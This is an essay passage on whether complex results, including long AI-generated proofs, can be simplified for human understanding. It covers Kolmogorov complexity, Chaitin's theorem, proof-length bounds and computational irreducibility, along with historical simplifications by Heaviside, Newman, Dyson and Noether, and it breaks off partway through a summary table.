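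Few scientists would dispute the first premise, and the third is plausible too. Natural selection favoured ancestors who could find food and get along with each other, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if the same abilities were enough to understand every truth about physics. Human success with quantum theory shows that our abilities extend well beyond those tasks, but not that they are enough for all of physics.

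The argument depends mostly on the second premise. Chomsky supports it with the example of language. Children learn a language from little evidence because their minds consider only certain kinds of grammar, and the same restriction would stop them from learning a very different kind of language. He also points to rats, which can learn many mazes but not one that requires turning right at every prime-numbered fork.

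Neither example quite establishes the premise. Adults can learn formal logic or programming languages through deliberate study, despite the restriction on what children pick up naturally. The philosopher Daniel Dennett objects that a rat can't even understand the question about prime numbers. People can at least state the questions that McGinn thinks they can never answer.

McGinn's example is the connection between the brain and consciousness. Introspection gives people concepts of experience, and observation gives them concepts of brain tissue, but he argues that neither can lead to a concept of whatever connects the two. In his view, the connection would be natural and might be obvious to a different kind of mind. This argument assumes that people can form concepts only by staying close to what they introspect or observe. Physicists' concept of a quantum field suggests that theory can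 take people much further.

### The universality reply

Deutsch, whose oracle could predict any experiment, offers a more general reply in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that one fairly simple kind of machine can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. A person with a pen and enough paper can follow such a machine's instructions. A more advanced mind could therefore outdo a person at computation only in speed and memory, and people can build tools that provide both. Deutsch concludes that people can understand anything that can be explained. He thinks that denying this means claiming that part of the world is inexplicable, which he considers little different from believing in the supernatural.

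This reply answers the comparison with animals rather well. A rat can't follow written instructions for finding prime numbers, however much paper it has. If the ability to follow any set of instructions is a threshold, people have crossed it and rats haven't, and there may be no higher threshold for an AI system to cross. We then couldn't use the difference between a rat and a person to draw conclusions about the difference between a person and a machine.

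It is less convincing as an account of understanding. A language model with 100 billion parameters typically performs about 200 billion multiplications and additions to produce one word. A person taking ten seconds over each would need more than 60,000 years to do them by hand. Someone who lived that long and made no mistakes would know which word the model produced, but could explain why no better than if they had read the word on a screen. John Searle made a similar point in 1980 by imagining a person in a closed room who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without knowing any Chinese.

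The person, the rulebook and the paper may together understand Chinese, as Searle's opponents could argue, but that would not be human understanding, just as an AI system's private understanding would not be.

Deutsch could also say that explaining is more than calculating. People don't hold thousands of separate steps in mind. They notice a pattern in the steps, name it and then think with the name, as a mathematician can use the term "Kempe chain" without picturing each country in it. By repeating this they can take in enormously long arguments, and in future they might even add memory to their brains. This is a better reply, but it no longer follows from Turing's result, which is only that a person can carry out every step of a computation. The reply also assumes that the steps always fall into patterns few and simple enough for a person to think with, and the 200-terabyte proof gives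 some reason to doubt that.

Michael Vlerick and Maarten Boudry distinguish two possibilities that McGinn conflates. People might be unable to represent the correct theory in any form, or they might be able to represent it but find it so unintuitive that it never feels like an explanation. Vlerick and Boudry argue that McGinn has established at most the second, which is much less alarming. Nobody can picture a particle that has no definite position, yet physicists can write down quantum theory, teach it, say what would happen if an experiment were changed and recognise where the theory stops applying. By the standard of the four abilities, they understand a great deal of it, whether or not it ever feels natural.

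The distinction leaves room for an intermediate case, in which people can represent every part of a theory and find no part especially strange, but can get its consequences only by calculating them. The four-colour theorem is close to this. A child can check that a colouring of one of the 633 configurations is correct, and nothing about the configurations is foreign to human thought. Mathematicians lack an idea that would make it unnecessary to check them one by one, and neither McGinn's argument nor Deutsch's settles whether such an idea exists.

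## Whether a simpler theory always exists

Nobody knows whether the four-colour theorem has a short proof, but mathematicians have proved that short proofs and short descriptions do not always exist. The third premise of the simplification argument is that a simpler version exists and can be found. How much this finding matters for that premise depends on whether the results scientists care about are typical.

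### Theories as short programs

In 1686 Leibniz pointed out that for any finite set of points, even points scattered at random, there is an equation whose curve passes through all of them. Saying that the points obey a law therefore means nothing unless the law is simpler than the points. Chaitin (2005), in *Epistemology as Information Theory*, makes this precise by treating a theory as a computer program that calculates the facts. The theory is successful to the extent that the program is shorter than the facts.

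The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then stops. A row of 10,000 ones has very low complexity because a short program can print a 1 and repeat that step until it has printed 10,000 of them. The digits of π look random, but Grünwald and Vitányi note in *Algorithmic Information Theory* (2008) that a short program can print as many of them as anyone wants. A program that prints the results of 10,000 coin tosses almost always has to contain nearly the whole list.

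K(x) depends on the programming language, but only up to a fixed amount. A program written in one language can run in another by adding a translator, whose length is the same for every x. If the translator takes 100,000 bits, the difference hardly matters for a billion bits of data. But for theories that fit on one page, the choice of language could decide which of two theories is shorter.

### Why most objects have no short description

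There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 bits. Shortening one of them by more than 10 bits requires a program of at most 989 bits that prints it. Programs are also strings of bits, so there are 1 + 2 + 4 + ... + 2⁹⁸⁹ = 2⁹⁹⁰ − 1 programs of that length or less. Each prints at most one string, so fewer than 1 in 1,024 of the strings can be shortened by more than 10 bits, and fewer than one in a million by more than 20.

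The proportions are the same for strings of any length. *New Applications of the Incompressibility Method* states that at least half of all strings can't be shortened by more than one bit, and at least three-quarters can't be shortened by more than two. Better programmers or AI systems couldn't change this, because there are too few short programs to produce all the strings.

This would refute the third premise if that premise covered every possible body of facts, but the facts scientists collect are not a random sample of all possible strings.

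### Chaitin's theorem

Suppose a scientist has a million-bit theory of some data and wants to prove that no shorter theory would work. Gregory Chaitin showed that such proofs are almost never possible. *On Constructivity and the Rosser Property* (2016) states the theorem for any consistent set of axioms that includes basic arithmetic and whose theorems a program can list. For each such set, there is a number c such that the axioms can't prove that any particular string has complexity greater than c. A program can calculate a suitable c from the axioms.

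The proof resembles the paradox of "the smallest number that nobody can describe in under twenty words", which is itself a description in under twenty words. Suppose some axioms prove only truths, and a 10,000-bit program lists everything they prove. Adding a few hundred bits might be enough to make the program stop at the first theorem of the form "the complexity of w is greater than 1,000,000" and print w. If it ever reached such a theorem, a program of under 11,000 bits would have printed a string that needs a program of more than a million bits. This is a contradiction, so the axioms prove no such theorem, even though, by the counting argument, almost every string of two million bits has a complexity above one million.

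The way to show that a shorter theory exists is to find it, but beyond a certain size nobody can show that there isn't one. Critics of the third premise therefore shouldn't be expected to prove that some large body of data has no simpler theory. The theorem doesn't help defenders of the premise much either, because the claim that a simpler theory may still turn up can be made about any data, even a list of coin tosses.

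A computer search doesn't get around this, because no program can calculate K(x) for every x. Ordinary compression software gives only an upper limit. If it compresses a file to half its size, the file's complexity is at most about half its original size, and may be far less.

Since infinitely many mathematical facts can't be derived from anything simpler than themselves, Chaitin thinks mathematics is more like biology, with its complicated organisms, than like physics, where people hope for equations that fit on a T-shirt. *Aspects of Chaitin's Omega* (2017) notes that his philosophical interpretations have drawn criticism. Such facts are not especially rare. *Ruling Out Short Proofs of Unprovable Sentences is Hard* (2023) shows that as sentences get longer, the share of them that are true but unprovable statements that a string is random does not shrink to zero. But these statements are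 common for the same reason that random strings are common, and few mathematicians would want to know any particular one.

### How long the shortest proof can be

A program could in principle find out whether a theorem has a fifty-page proof by checking every possible fifty-page text, but in practice there are far too many to check. A single page of 2,000 characters, drawn from an alphabet of 50, could contain any of 50²⁰⁰⁰ texts, a number with nearly 3,400 digits.

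A general guarantee would be more useful. Perhaps any theorem that takes n symbols to state has a proof of at most B(n) symbols, where B is some formula that a program can calculate. If so, we could find out whether a sentence is provable by counting its symbols, calculating B(n), and checking every text up to that length. If none of the texts is a proof, the sentence is unprovable, because a provable sentence would have a proof of at most B(n) symbols.

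This procedure would give the right answer for every sentence. But *Teaching Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2023) explains that provability in such theories is undecidable, meaning no program can always give the right answer. So no such formula exists. However fast B grows, some theorem's shortest proof is longer than B(n). Infinitely many theorems have proofs that all exceed any given limit, since a program could look up a finite number of exceptions in a table.

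If a sentence has a proof, there is an upper limit on the length of its shortest proof. *Upper-Bounding Proof Length with the Busy Beaver* (2014) considers a program that goes through all possible proofs, shortest first, and stops when it finds a proof of a given sentence. The Busy Beaver function gives the most that any program of a certain length can do before it stops, so its value for this program's length is an upper limit on the length of the proof. Nobody can calculate this limit in general, because the Busy Beaver function grows faster than any function a program can calculate.

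Some theorems therefore have no proof of manageable length. This is less of a problem for AI's results than it seems, because an AI system has to find a proof before anyone can try to simplify it, and it won't write down a proof too long for the universe to hold. The shortest proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, can't be longer than the 17 million lines that Lean has already checked, and a far shorter version appeared within a week. But AI systems can still write proofs much longer than anyone can read, and the argument about B(n) doesn't show which of those have readable versions.

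Some evidence suggests that AI-written proofs are often longer than necessary. In *Studying proof data with proof theory*, Aryal (2026) compared mathlib, Lean's main library, with 96 projects from OpenAI's library of AI-written mathematics and some smaller collections. A proof becomes shorter if its author proves each repeated piece once, as a lemma, and then reuses it. The mathlib proofs achieved 73 percent of the shortening possible this way, and the AI-written proofs achieved 31 percent. Automated routines explain part of the gap, since among proofs that don't call any, the figures were 86 percent for mathlib and 55 percent for the AI-written proofs.

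Suppose a proof has 1,000 steps when fully written out, and reuse could save 400 of them. Achieving 73 percent of that saving would leave 708 steps, while achieving 31 percent would leave 876. Aryal also found that intermediate claims made 40 percent of OpenAI's proofs longer, compared with 13 percent of those in mathlib. It should be possible to shorten many AI proofs by fixing such problems, but that alone won't reduce a million lines to fifty pages.

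### Stronger axioms and better concepts

Kurt Gödel found in 1936 that stronger axioms can shorten some proofs enormously, so a proof that is hopelessly long from one set of axioms may be short from another. For example, let T be a standard set of axioms for arithmetic, and consider the sentence "no proof from T of at most m symbols leads to a contradiction". Even if m is 10¹⁰⁰, the sentence is fairly short, because writing m in binary takes only about 330 digits.

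T can prove this sentence, for instance by checking all the shorter proofs. But *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) states a theorem that any proof of it from T has a length of at least m raised to some fixed positive power. If that power were one half, the proof would need at least 10⁵⁰ symbols. If mathematicians add the axiom that no proof from T of any length leads to a contradiction, the sentence follows almost immediately.

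The shorter proof persuades only people who accept the extra axiom, and someone who doubted T would have no reason to accept it. The argument about B(n) also applies to the stronger theory, so some of its theorems have enormous shortest proofs too, and no single set of axioms will make every proof short.

An example by the logician George Boolos is closer to what mathematicians do when they find a better concept. It uses a fast-growing function f, whose first row is f(1, n) = 2n and whose second is f(2, n) = 2ⁿ. Each row repeats the operation in the row before, so f(3, n) is a tower of n twos, each the exponent of the one below. f(4, 4) is a tower of 65,536 twos, and f(5, 5) is far larger. Suppose the number 1 has some property, and whenever a number has it, the next number has it too. The task is to prove that f(5, 5) has the property.

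One way to prove that f(5, 5) has the property is to prove it for 2, then for 3, and so on, which takes about f(5, 5) steps. The short proof introduces a new concept. A set of numbers is inductive if it contains 1 and the number after each of its members, and a number is reachable if it belongs to every inductive set. The first row of f turns reachable numbers into reachable numbers. If one row does this, so does the next, because it only repeats the row before. Applying this step four times shows that the fifth row does it too, so f(5, 5) is reachable. The numbers with the property form an inductive set, so f(5, 5) is one of them.

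*Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) points out that Boolos proved the enormous lower limit for a restricted logic. This logic is first-order, so its statements can be about numbers but not sets of numbers, and it is "cut-free", so a proof can't establish a lemma and then use it. The short proof needs both lemmas and statements about sets.

In *Who Finds the Short Proof?* (2022), Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues gave Boolos's problem to several automated theorem provers. None could solve it unaided. But once the researchers supplied definitions very like "inductive" and "reachable", the provers discovered the lemmas and found a short proof. When the researchers combined the two definitions into one, a prover took a few milliseconds. Today's AI systems are much more capable and might also invent the definitions.

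The problem seemed to need an astronomically long proof until somebody thought of the right concept. The same could be true of the four-colour theorem, since nobody has ruled out a better concept that would make its hundreds of cases unnecessary. But speed-up results don't show that every long proof has a short counterpart.

### Irreducible processes

In physics and biology, a theory can be very short and still give no quick way to predict what will happen. Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if there is no substantially faster way to find its state after a million steps than going through every step.

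Wolfram's main examples are elementary cellular automata. Each is a row of black and white cells that all change colour at once, according to a rule based on each cell and its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight colour patterns, and the rule gives a new colour for each pattern, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Eight bits therefore determine everything that happens from a given start. Some rules still produce patterns that look random, and rule 110 can simulate any computer, which makes it irreducible. Wolfram suggested that irreducible systems are common in nature and that this is why people find complex systems hard to understand.

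In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld reply that scientists seldom need every detail. They used a method called coarse-graining, in which they divided the row into blocks, replaced each block with a single cell, and looked for a rule that the new cells follow exactly. They succeeded for 240 of the 256 automata, and don't know whether they failed on the other 16 because of limited computing power or for some deeper reason.

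Under rule 146, a cell turns black if it and both neighbours are black, or if it is white and exactly one neighbour is black. Otherwise it turns white. The result looks random. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells in threes and counted a block as black only if all three cells were black. These blocks follow the much simpler rule 128, in which a black block stays black only if both neighbouring blocks are black. This happens because three cells in a row can all be black only if those three and one more on each side were all black one step earlier. Three steps earlier, nine cells, or three whole blocks, must have been black.

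This makes some predictions very easy. A solid run of 1,001 black cells loses one cell at each end at every step, so we know without running the automaton that one cell will be left after 500 steps. But the coarse rule gives no information about the random-looking pattern around the run.

The coarse description often has a familiar name. Rule 184 is a simple model of traffic on a one-lane road, in which a black cell is a car that moves forward if the cell in front is empty. Israeli and Goldenfeld's *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* groups the cells in pairs by how many cars they contain, and the three kinds of pair correspond roughly to empty road, flowing traffic and traffic jams.

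The evidence is weaker for systems known to be irreducible. Nobody has proved that rule 146 is irreducible. Rule 110 is the only one of the 256 with such a proof, and the only simple rule that Israeli and Goldenfeld found for it is trivial. That simple rule relies on a five-cell pattern that rule 110 never produces, so any copies present at the start disappear after one step. The longer paper has a better example, an automaton with 14 colours that can imitate all the others. When its cells are grouped in pairs, a four-colour version represents three kinds of lasting structure and leaves out everything else.

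Israeli and Goldenfeld argue that it should usually be possible to coarse-grain a cellular automaton at a large enough scale. The rule for large blocks has an enormous table, but a short program can generate it from the original rule, so the table has a very low Kolmogorov complexity for its size. In their experiments, automata with less complex tables were easier to coarse-grain, though they haven't proved that the low complexity is the reason. Even when a coarse rule exists, it may be too crude to be interesting.

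Real gases show that coarse-graining can be extremely useful. *Prediction* (2010) notes that the path of each air molecule in an office becomes unpredictable after a few collisions. Boyle's law still works because individual paths make no difference to the relation between pressure and volume. But the system determines which coarse descriptions follow rules of their own, and people can only choose among those. If they want to know something that depends on the details, such as the exact path of one molecule, a simple theory of pressure won't help.

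### Whether important results are typical

Several observations suggest that useful results are simpler than random strings. Shalyt and colleagues observe that many physical systems obey compact equations that apply everywhere. In mathematics, a theorem that much other work depends on probably captures something its applications have in common. And a model that keeps predicting new data correctly must have captured some regularity, even if nobody can say what it is. A billion-bit model that correctly predicts a trillion bits of data is already a much shorter description of that data.

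Past successes, however, come from a biased sample. People could work only with theories simple enough to remember and use, so those theories fill the textbooks. People may have ignored other phenomena because no simple theory fitted them. Chaitin admits in a footnote that everything looks pink through rose-coloured glasses, and that a system of the world works by leaving out whatever doesn't fit.

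Scientists do well by preferring simple theories, but this doesn't settle whether a simpler theory always exists, either. Grünwald and Vitányi stress that the preference is a good strategy even if the truth is very complex. With little data, a complicated theory is likely to fit accidents in the data along with the real pattern, so a simpler one often predicts better.

The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* argues that human theories have to fit in people's heads, while AI models can hold far more and so have less need for compact theories. Their contributions to science may therefore come disproportionately from areas where no compact theory exists.

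Selection can explain why the theories we know are simple, but it explains less well why they keep working on phenomena that nobody had in mind when choosing them. The Transmitter points out that Newton's theory predicted the planets barely more accurately than Ptolemy's, but that its single law also covered falling apples and the tides. That is good evidence that gravity really is simple. We have much less evidence of this kind for the brain or protein shapes, so the third premise is safer for fundamental physics than for most of biology.

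An opaque model is not evidence that its subject has no simple theory. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a model on tens of millions of simulated orbits. The model predicted future positions very accurately. But when the researchers adapted it to infer the forces behind the orbits, the forces it inferred implied nonsensical laws of gravity, which differed from one part of the data to another. Yet the orbits had a simple theory, since the researchers had used Newton's laws to simulate them.

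### Short theories and intelligible ones

A short theory may still be very hard to understand. Programmers can shorten a program by deleting the comments and giving every variable a one-letter name, but this makes it harder to read. The shortest possible program would be even harder to read. It would look like random noise, because someone could use any substantial pattern in its text to shorten it further.

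Kolmogorov complexity also doesn't depend on how long a program takes to run. A short program can go through all possible proofs, shortest first, until it finds one of a given theorem. That program and the theorem together describe the theorem's shortest proof, so the description is hardly longer than the theorem itself, however long the proof is. A person could understand every line of the program without knowing why the theorem is true. Similarly, anyone can learn the eight bits that define rule 110 in a minute, but the rule fails de Regt's test of intelligibility because knowing those bits doesn't let a person see its consequences without calculation.

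Chaitin therefore claims too much when he writes that "understanding is compression". His best argument is that writing a program forces people to understand a subject properly, because they can't leave gaps for a machine to fill. That is a good reason to value programming, but someone can write the proof-searching program without gaps and still not understand the theorems it proves. The Transmitter makes the more modest claim that compression matters because it lets people run a theory in their heads. If so, a shorter theory is better only when it is also easier to think with.

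People often find a theory easier to think with if it leaves things out. Suppose a coin lands heads 70 percent of the time, and someone records a million tosses. The best lossless compression of the record takes about 881,000 bits, and nearly all of them specify which tosses came up heads. Most people would say they understood the record once they knew that the coin lands heads 70 percent of the time.

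Grünwald and Vitányi describe a way to separate an object's structure from its noise. The first part of the object's description specifies a set of similar objects, which captures the structure, and the second part identifies the object within that set, which captures the noise. Someone sending a picture of rain over a slow connection could send only the first part and let the receiver put the drops anywhere. The new picture would differ from the original in almost every detail but show everything most people would want to know about the rain.

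A longer explanation can also be easier to learn from than the shortest one. One definition of a derivative is enough to prove every theorem about derivatives, but a student who learned only that one would miss the other ways of thinking on Thurston's list. A program that removed the repetition would save space but make the subject harder to learn. Mathematicians can prove theorems about the length of a description because they have defined length exactly. Without a similar definition of intelligibility, they have no theorem yet that shows which results have an account people could understand.

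## How hard results became teachable before AI

No theorem settles the matter, so the simplification argument relies on history. In *The Phenomenology of Mathematical Truth* (1997), the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota stated its first premise in the strongest form, claiming that every theorem is "eventually proved trivial", as when a fifty-page proof shrinks to half a page. (*Gian-Carlo Rota (1932-1999)* (2004) reproduces the passage.) The word "eventually" makes his claim impossible to refute, because a theorem that is still hard may only need more time. But history does show how people simplified results and how long it took them.

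### Better notation

James Clerk Maxwell's *Treatise on Electricity and Magnetism* (1873) presented a theory with 20 fundamental equations, most of them written out separately for each direction in space. Oliver Heaviside, a telegraph operator who had left school at 16, read the book the year it appeared. He later said he did not really understand the theory until he had rewritten it (Hunt, *Oliver Heaviside*, 2012).

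Some of the rewriting changed only the notation. The magnetic field H has a strength and a direction at every point, so describing it at a point takes three numbers. Maxwell usually needed three equations where Heaviside wrote one equation between vectors. But Heaviside's final four equations would still make eight in the old notation, so notation explains only part of the reduction from 20.

Much of the rest came from choosing different quantities. Maxwell had built his theory around two potentials, A and Ψ, from which people could calculate the fields. In the summer of 1884 Heaviside was trying to work out how energy travels to a telegraph wire. After a laborious calculation he found that the energy flow is E × H, where E is the electric field. He thought such a simple law ought to follow directly from the basic equations, so he worked backwards to find equations that would give it.

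Maxwell's equation for the electric field was E = −∂A/∂t − ∇Ψ, where A and Ψ are potentials. Heaviside took the curl of both sides. The curl of a field measures how it circulates around a point. The curl of a gradient such as ∇Ψ is always zero, and the curl of A is μH, where H is the magnetic field and μ depends on the material. This leaves ∇ × E = −μ ∂H/∂t, which relates the circulation of the electric field to the change in the magnetic field without either potential.

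Heaviside said he then did more work in a week than in all the years before. Few people noticed the work, which he published in a weekly trade journal that paid him about £40 a year. A new editor cancelled his series after asking around and finding nobody who read it. In 1888 the physicist Oliver Lodge praised his work in a public lecture, and Heinrich Hertz's experiments with electromagnetic waves made Maxwell's theory famous. Heaviside's equations had become standard by the late 1890s, more than ten years after he wrote them. IEEE Spectrum's *The Long Road to Maxwell's Equations* (2014) suggests that adoption of the theory might have taken decades longer without the small group of physicists who reworked it after Maxwell.

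### A shorter argument

The prime number theorem says that the number of primes up to x is close to x/log x, with a percentage error that shrinks towards zero as x grows. Jacques Hadamard and Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin proved it independently in 1896. They first showed that the Riemann zeta function, which encodes the primes, is never zero on a certain vertical line in the plane of complex numbers. Then they deduced the theorem from that. (The Riemann hypothesis is a much stronger claim about the zeros of the same function.)

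Hadamard's paper was about 20 pages long, according to Art of Problem Solving's *Prime Number Theorem*, and de la Vallée Poussin needed about 25 pages for the first stage alone. That stage, which shows that the zeta function has no zeros on the line where the real part is 1, soon shrank to a few lines. Let m be the order of the zero at a point on this line off the horizontal axis, with m = 0 if there is no zero there, and let n be the order at the point twice as far from the axis. A certain sum over the primes can't be negative, because every term contains the fourth power of a real number. Expanding the fourth power and examining the sum near the line gives 6 − 8m − 2n ≥ 0. If m were 1 or more, the left side would be at most −2, so m is 0.

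The second stage stayed difficult for much longer. In 1980 Donald Newman published a four-page proof of the whole theorem. He showed that a certain error is at most 2B/R plus an amount that shrinks to zero, where B is fixed and R can be arbitrarily large, so the error must vanish in the limit. Zagier (1997) streamlined the proof in *Newman's Short Proof of the Prime Number Theorem*, also four pages long, which uses hardly anything beyond Cauchy's theorem, a standard result in a first course on complex analysis.

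Newman's proof of the prime number theorem came 84 years after the first proofs. In 1949, Atle Selberg and Paul Erdős found a celebrated proof that avoided complex analysis, so readers needed less background. But the argument was harder, and Zagier calls it very intricate and much less clearly motivated than the older kind.

### A new representation

Quantum electrodynamics describes electrons as repelling each other by exchanging photons. Two electrons can exchange any number of photons, and physicists have to add up the contributions from all the possibilities. Each extra photon makes a contribution roughly 137 times smaller, so the contributions with the fewest photons should be enough. But one of Werner Heisenberg's students attempted the first round of corrections in the mid-1930s and faced hundreds of algebraic terms, some four or five lines long, as Kaiser recounts in *Physics and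 Feynman's Diagrams*. Many calculations also gave infinity as the answer.

In the spring of 1948, at a private meeting in Pennsylvania, Richard Feynman showed how to organise such calculations by drawing them. A straight line represents an electron moving between two points, and a wavy line represents a photon. Where they meet, the electron emits or absorbs the photon. Each line and meeting point stands for a factor in a formula. The physicist draws every possible diagram, multiplies the factors in each, sums over all the places where the lines could meet, and adds up the results. When two electrons exchange two photons, there are nine diagrams.

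Hardly anyone could follow Richard Feynman when he presented his diagrams at the 1948 Pocono conference. Niels Bohr and Paul Dirac wanted to know how the diagrams fitted the established principles of quantum physics, and others asked what the rules were. Julian Schwinger had just spent most of the day deriving a method that used no diagrams.

Freeman Dyson, a young physicist at Cornell, talked at length with both men that year. In the autumn he proved that their methods, and a third by Tomonaga Sin-Itiro, were mathematically equivalent. Because the diagrams gave the same answers as a derivation that experts accepted, nobody had to take them on trust any longer. Dyson also derived the diagrams from first principles, and *The S Matrix in Quantum Electrodynamics* (1949) set out his detailed rules for calculating to any level of approximation. His papers appeared months before Feynman's.

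The method spread through personal contact, not through the printed rules alone. Kaiser found 114 authors who used the diagrams in the journal *Physical Review* between 1949 and 1954. The great majority had learned from Dyson or from someone he had trained at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, and all but two of the others had dealt with Feynman directly. More than 80 percent were students or postdoctoral researchers when they started. Nobody from this network worked at the University of Pennsylvania, and one of Dyson's converts had to tell a graduate student there to change his dissertation topic or drop out.

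The method also spread to problems it didn't suit, which shows that a simple method can spread faster than an understanding of where it fails. For the strong nuclear force, the number corresponding to 1/137 was somewhere between 7 and 57, so more complicated diagrams contribute more, not less, and the first few can't be used to estimate the total. In 1951 Feynman warned Enrico Fermi not to believe any calculation that used the diagrams for this force. Yet more than half of the papers with diagrams in *Physical Review* in those years were about nuclear topics. Some of these papers used the diagrams only to classify reactions, which was reasonable.

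### A new concept

In 1905 Emanuel Lasker, the world chess champion, published a 97-page proof that every ideal of polynomials is the overlap of a finite number of basic ones. An ideal is a collection that contains the sum of any two of its members and every multiple of each member. For example, the multiples of xy form an ideal. They are exactly the polynomials that are multiples of both x and y, so this ideal is the overlap of two simpler ones. The equation xy = 0 likewise describes two simpler shapes, the crossing lines x = 0 and y = 0.

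Sixteen years later, Emmy Noether proved a more powerful theorem in 43 pages by asking which property of polynomials the proof needed. Her answer was that every sequence of ideals in which each is strictly larger than the last must end.

An ideal is indivisible if it isn't the overlap of two larger ideals, and bad if it isn't the overlap of finitely many indivisible ones. If there were any bad ideals, the stopping condition would guarantee one that no larger bad ideal contains. That ideal can't be indivisible, or it would not be bad, so it is the overlap of two larger ideals. Neither of those is bad, so each is the overlap of finitely many indivisible ideals. The original ideal is then the overlap of all the ideals in these two finite lists, which contradicts the assumption that it is bad. A second short argument shows that indivisible ideals are basic in Lasker's sense.

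This reasoning also applies to whole numbers, because it uses nothing specific to polynomials. For example, it shows that the multiples of 12 are the numbers divisible by both 4 and 3. Mathematicians who know the stopping condition can therefore learn one proof that covers many systems.

Modern proofs take less than a page, according to *The Specter of Simple(r) Proofs* (2018), but that length leaves out both the time it takes to learn about ideals and David Hilbert's earlier theorem that polynomials satisfy the stopping condition. Similarly, *The Specter of Simple(r) Proofs* says that Alan Turing's theory of computation lets people convey the essence of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem in one page, but only to readers who already know Turing's theory.

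### Results that stayed hard

After decades, mathematicians have still not simplified the proofs of the four-colour theorem and the classification of finite simple groups in this way. Another example is the 255-page proof Walter Feit and John Thompson published in 1963, which showed that every finite group with an odd number of elements breaks down into groups of prime size. Two later books reorganised the argument, but the new version is about as long as the original.

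A short paper can also depend on much longer earlier work. In 1974, Pierre Deligne completed the proof of the Weil conjectures, which concern counting solutions to equations, in about 30 pages. He estimated that the background filled another 2,000.

Some results become less well understood with time. Thurston wrote in his 1993 essay that few mathematicians by then understood anything close to what experts had known about foliations at the subject's height, though he had published at least his most important theorems. He thought many people later had a working understanding of three-dimensional spaces because he had put more effort into explaining them. He was also slow to publish his proofs about these spaces, which left others room to find their own.

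### Mochizuki and the abc conjecture

In August 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University announced a proof of the abc conjecture, at the end of about 500 pages of new theory. The conjecture is about sums a + b = c of positive whole numbers with no common factor. Let d be the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. Usually d is larger than c, but in 5 + 27 = 32, d is only 2 × 3 × 5 = 30. According to the conjecture, for any exponent greater than 1, only finitely many sums have c larger than d raised to that exponent.

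Three months later, O'Neil (2012), in *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved*, argued that whoever claims a proof must convince other mathematicians, who have no duty to work it out for themselves. Mochizuki did answer questions. In 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix travelled to Kyoto to discuss the proof with him, simplified the crucial step and concluded that it did not work. Mochizuki replied that their simplification left out something essential.

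Another mathematician, Joshi (2025), has tried to rebuild the theory. In *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy*, he presents Mochizuki's theory as a special case of his own and says that Mochizuki's papers lacked a way to exhibit the structures they depended on. His work has not settled the matter. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, is willing to assume that Mochizuki's work is correct but still counts it as a failure to pass on understanding.

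The first premise concerns established results, so this proof, which most specialists never accepted, is not a counterexample. It does show that an author who can answer questions is not always enough. It also shows how closely checking used to depend on understanding, because nobody could confirm the proof without first learning the theory. Mochizuki (2026), in *On the Formalization of IUT*, reports first steps towards writing the theory in Lean, which he presents as a means of communication as well as verification. A Lean proof, if one is ever completed, would end the argument about correctness, but people would still have to learn why the theory works.

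### What textbooks leave out

Textbooks make simplification seem to succeed nearly every time, because textbook writers choose mostly from results that have been simplified. If a field proves 100 hard results, simplifies 60 and leaves 40 in journals that only specialists read, a student who relies on textbooks sees a success rate of almost 100 percent instead of 60. Judging a process only by its successes is called survivorship bias.

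The same bias hides failed attempts at simplification. Maxwell stated some of his results in quaternions, four-part numbers that make the equations more compact. Heaviside tried them, found them "antiphysical and unnatural", and dropped them. Physicists argued about quaternions and vectors into the 1890s, but students today learn only vectors.

Published papers also hide the work behind successful results. Feynman (1965), in *The Development of the Space-Time View of Quantum Electrodynamics*, complained that scientists write articles to "cover all the tracks", leaving out blind alleys and initial wrong ideas. A historian who relied on the articles would underestimate how much trial and error a simple account took.

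Measuring how often simplification succeeds would require listing important hard results as they appeared, before anyone knew which would become easy, and following them for decades. The histories here were not chosen that way, so they show that people can simplify very hard results, but not that they usually do.

### Research debt

Results can also stay hard because nobody works on making them easier to understand. In *Research Debt* (2017), Chris Olah and Shan Carter compare poorly explained research to code that programmers write in a hurry and must untangle later. Their term covers bad notation and half-digested ideas as well as unclear writing. Everyone who enters the field has to study longer as a result.

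Their reasoning is partly arithmetic. If an author spends a hours on an explanation and each of N readers spends b hours understanding it, the total time is a + bN hours. Suppose a paper takes 10 hours to write up and 500 people each need 20 hours to understand it. The total is 10,010 hours. If the author spent 200 hours instead and each reader then needed only 5, the total would be 2,700. The readers would together save 7,500 hours, but the author would spend 190 more hours that could have gone into another result.

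In Olah and Carter's experience, many people would like to distil research but have no career path for it, because colleagues don't regard it as a real contribution. They don't think the main problem is researchers wanting their work to look difficult, though some may. A field can't hand the work to people who know less, because a good explanation often transforms the idea and can take as much insight as the discovery. Thurston similarly blamed a system that gives credit mainly for theorems, and Cohn observes that mathematicians still get less credit for polishing a discovery than for making it, even if they understand it better than the discoverer.

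Work that makes hard results easier to understand is sometimes rewarded. The Mathematical Association of America gave Zagier's four-page exposition its Chauvenet Prize in 2000. But Dyson, who made quantum electrodynamics usable, did not share the 1965 Nobel Prize that Feynman, Schwinger and Tomonaga received for the theory. Olah and Carter helped run *Distill*, a journal meant to give this kind of work proper recognition. ML Anthology's *Distill 2017* lists five papers for that year and no volumes after 2021.

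### How fast, and by whose labour

The table adds two cases to the four above. One is Niels Abel's theorem that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree. The other, in the last row, concerns a method for smoothing out the sharp points of certain three-dimensional shapes.

| Result | Hard version | Simpler version | Years between |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Electromagnetism | Maxwell, 20 equations, 1873 | Heaviside, 4 equations, 1885 | 12 |
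| Prime number theorem | Hadamard, about 20 pages, 1896 | Newman, 4 pages, 1980 | 84 |
| Quantum electrodynamics | Feynman's talk without stated rules, 1948 | Dyson's rules, 1949 | 1 |
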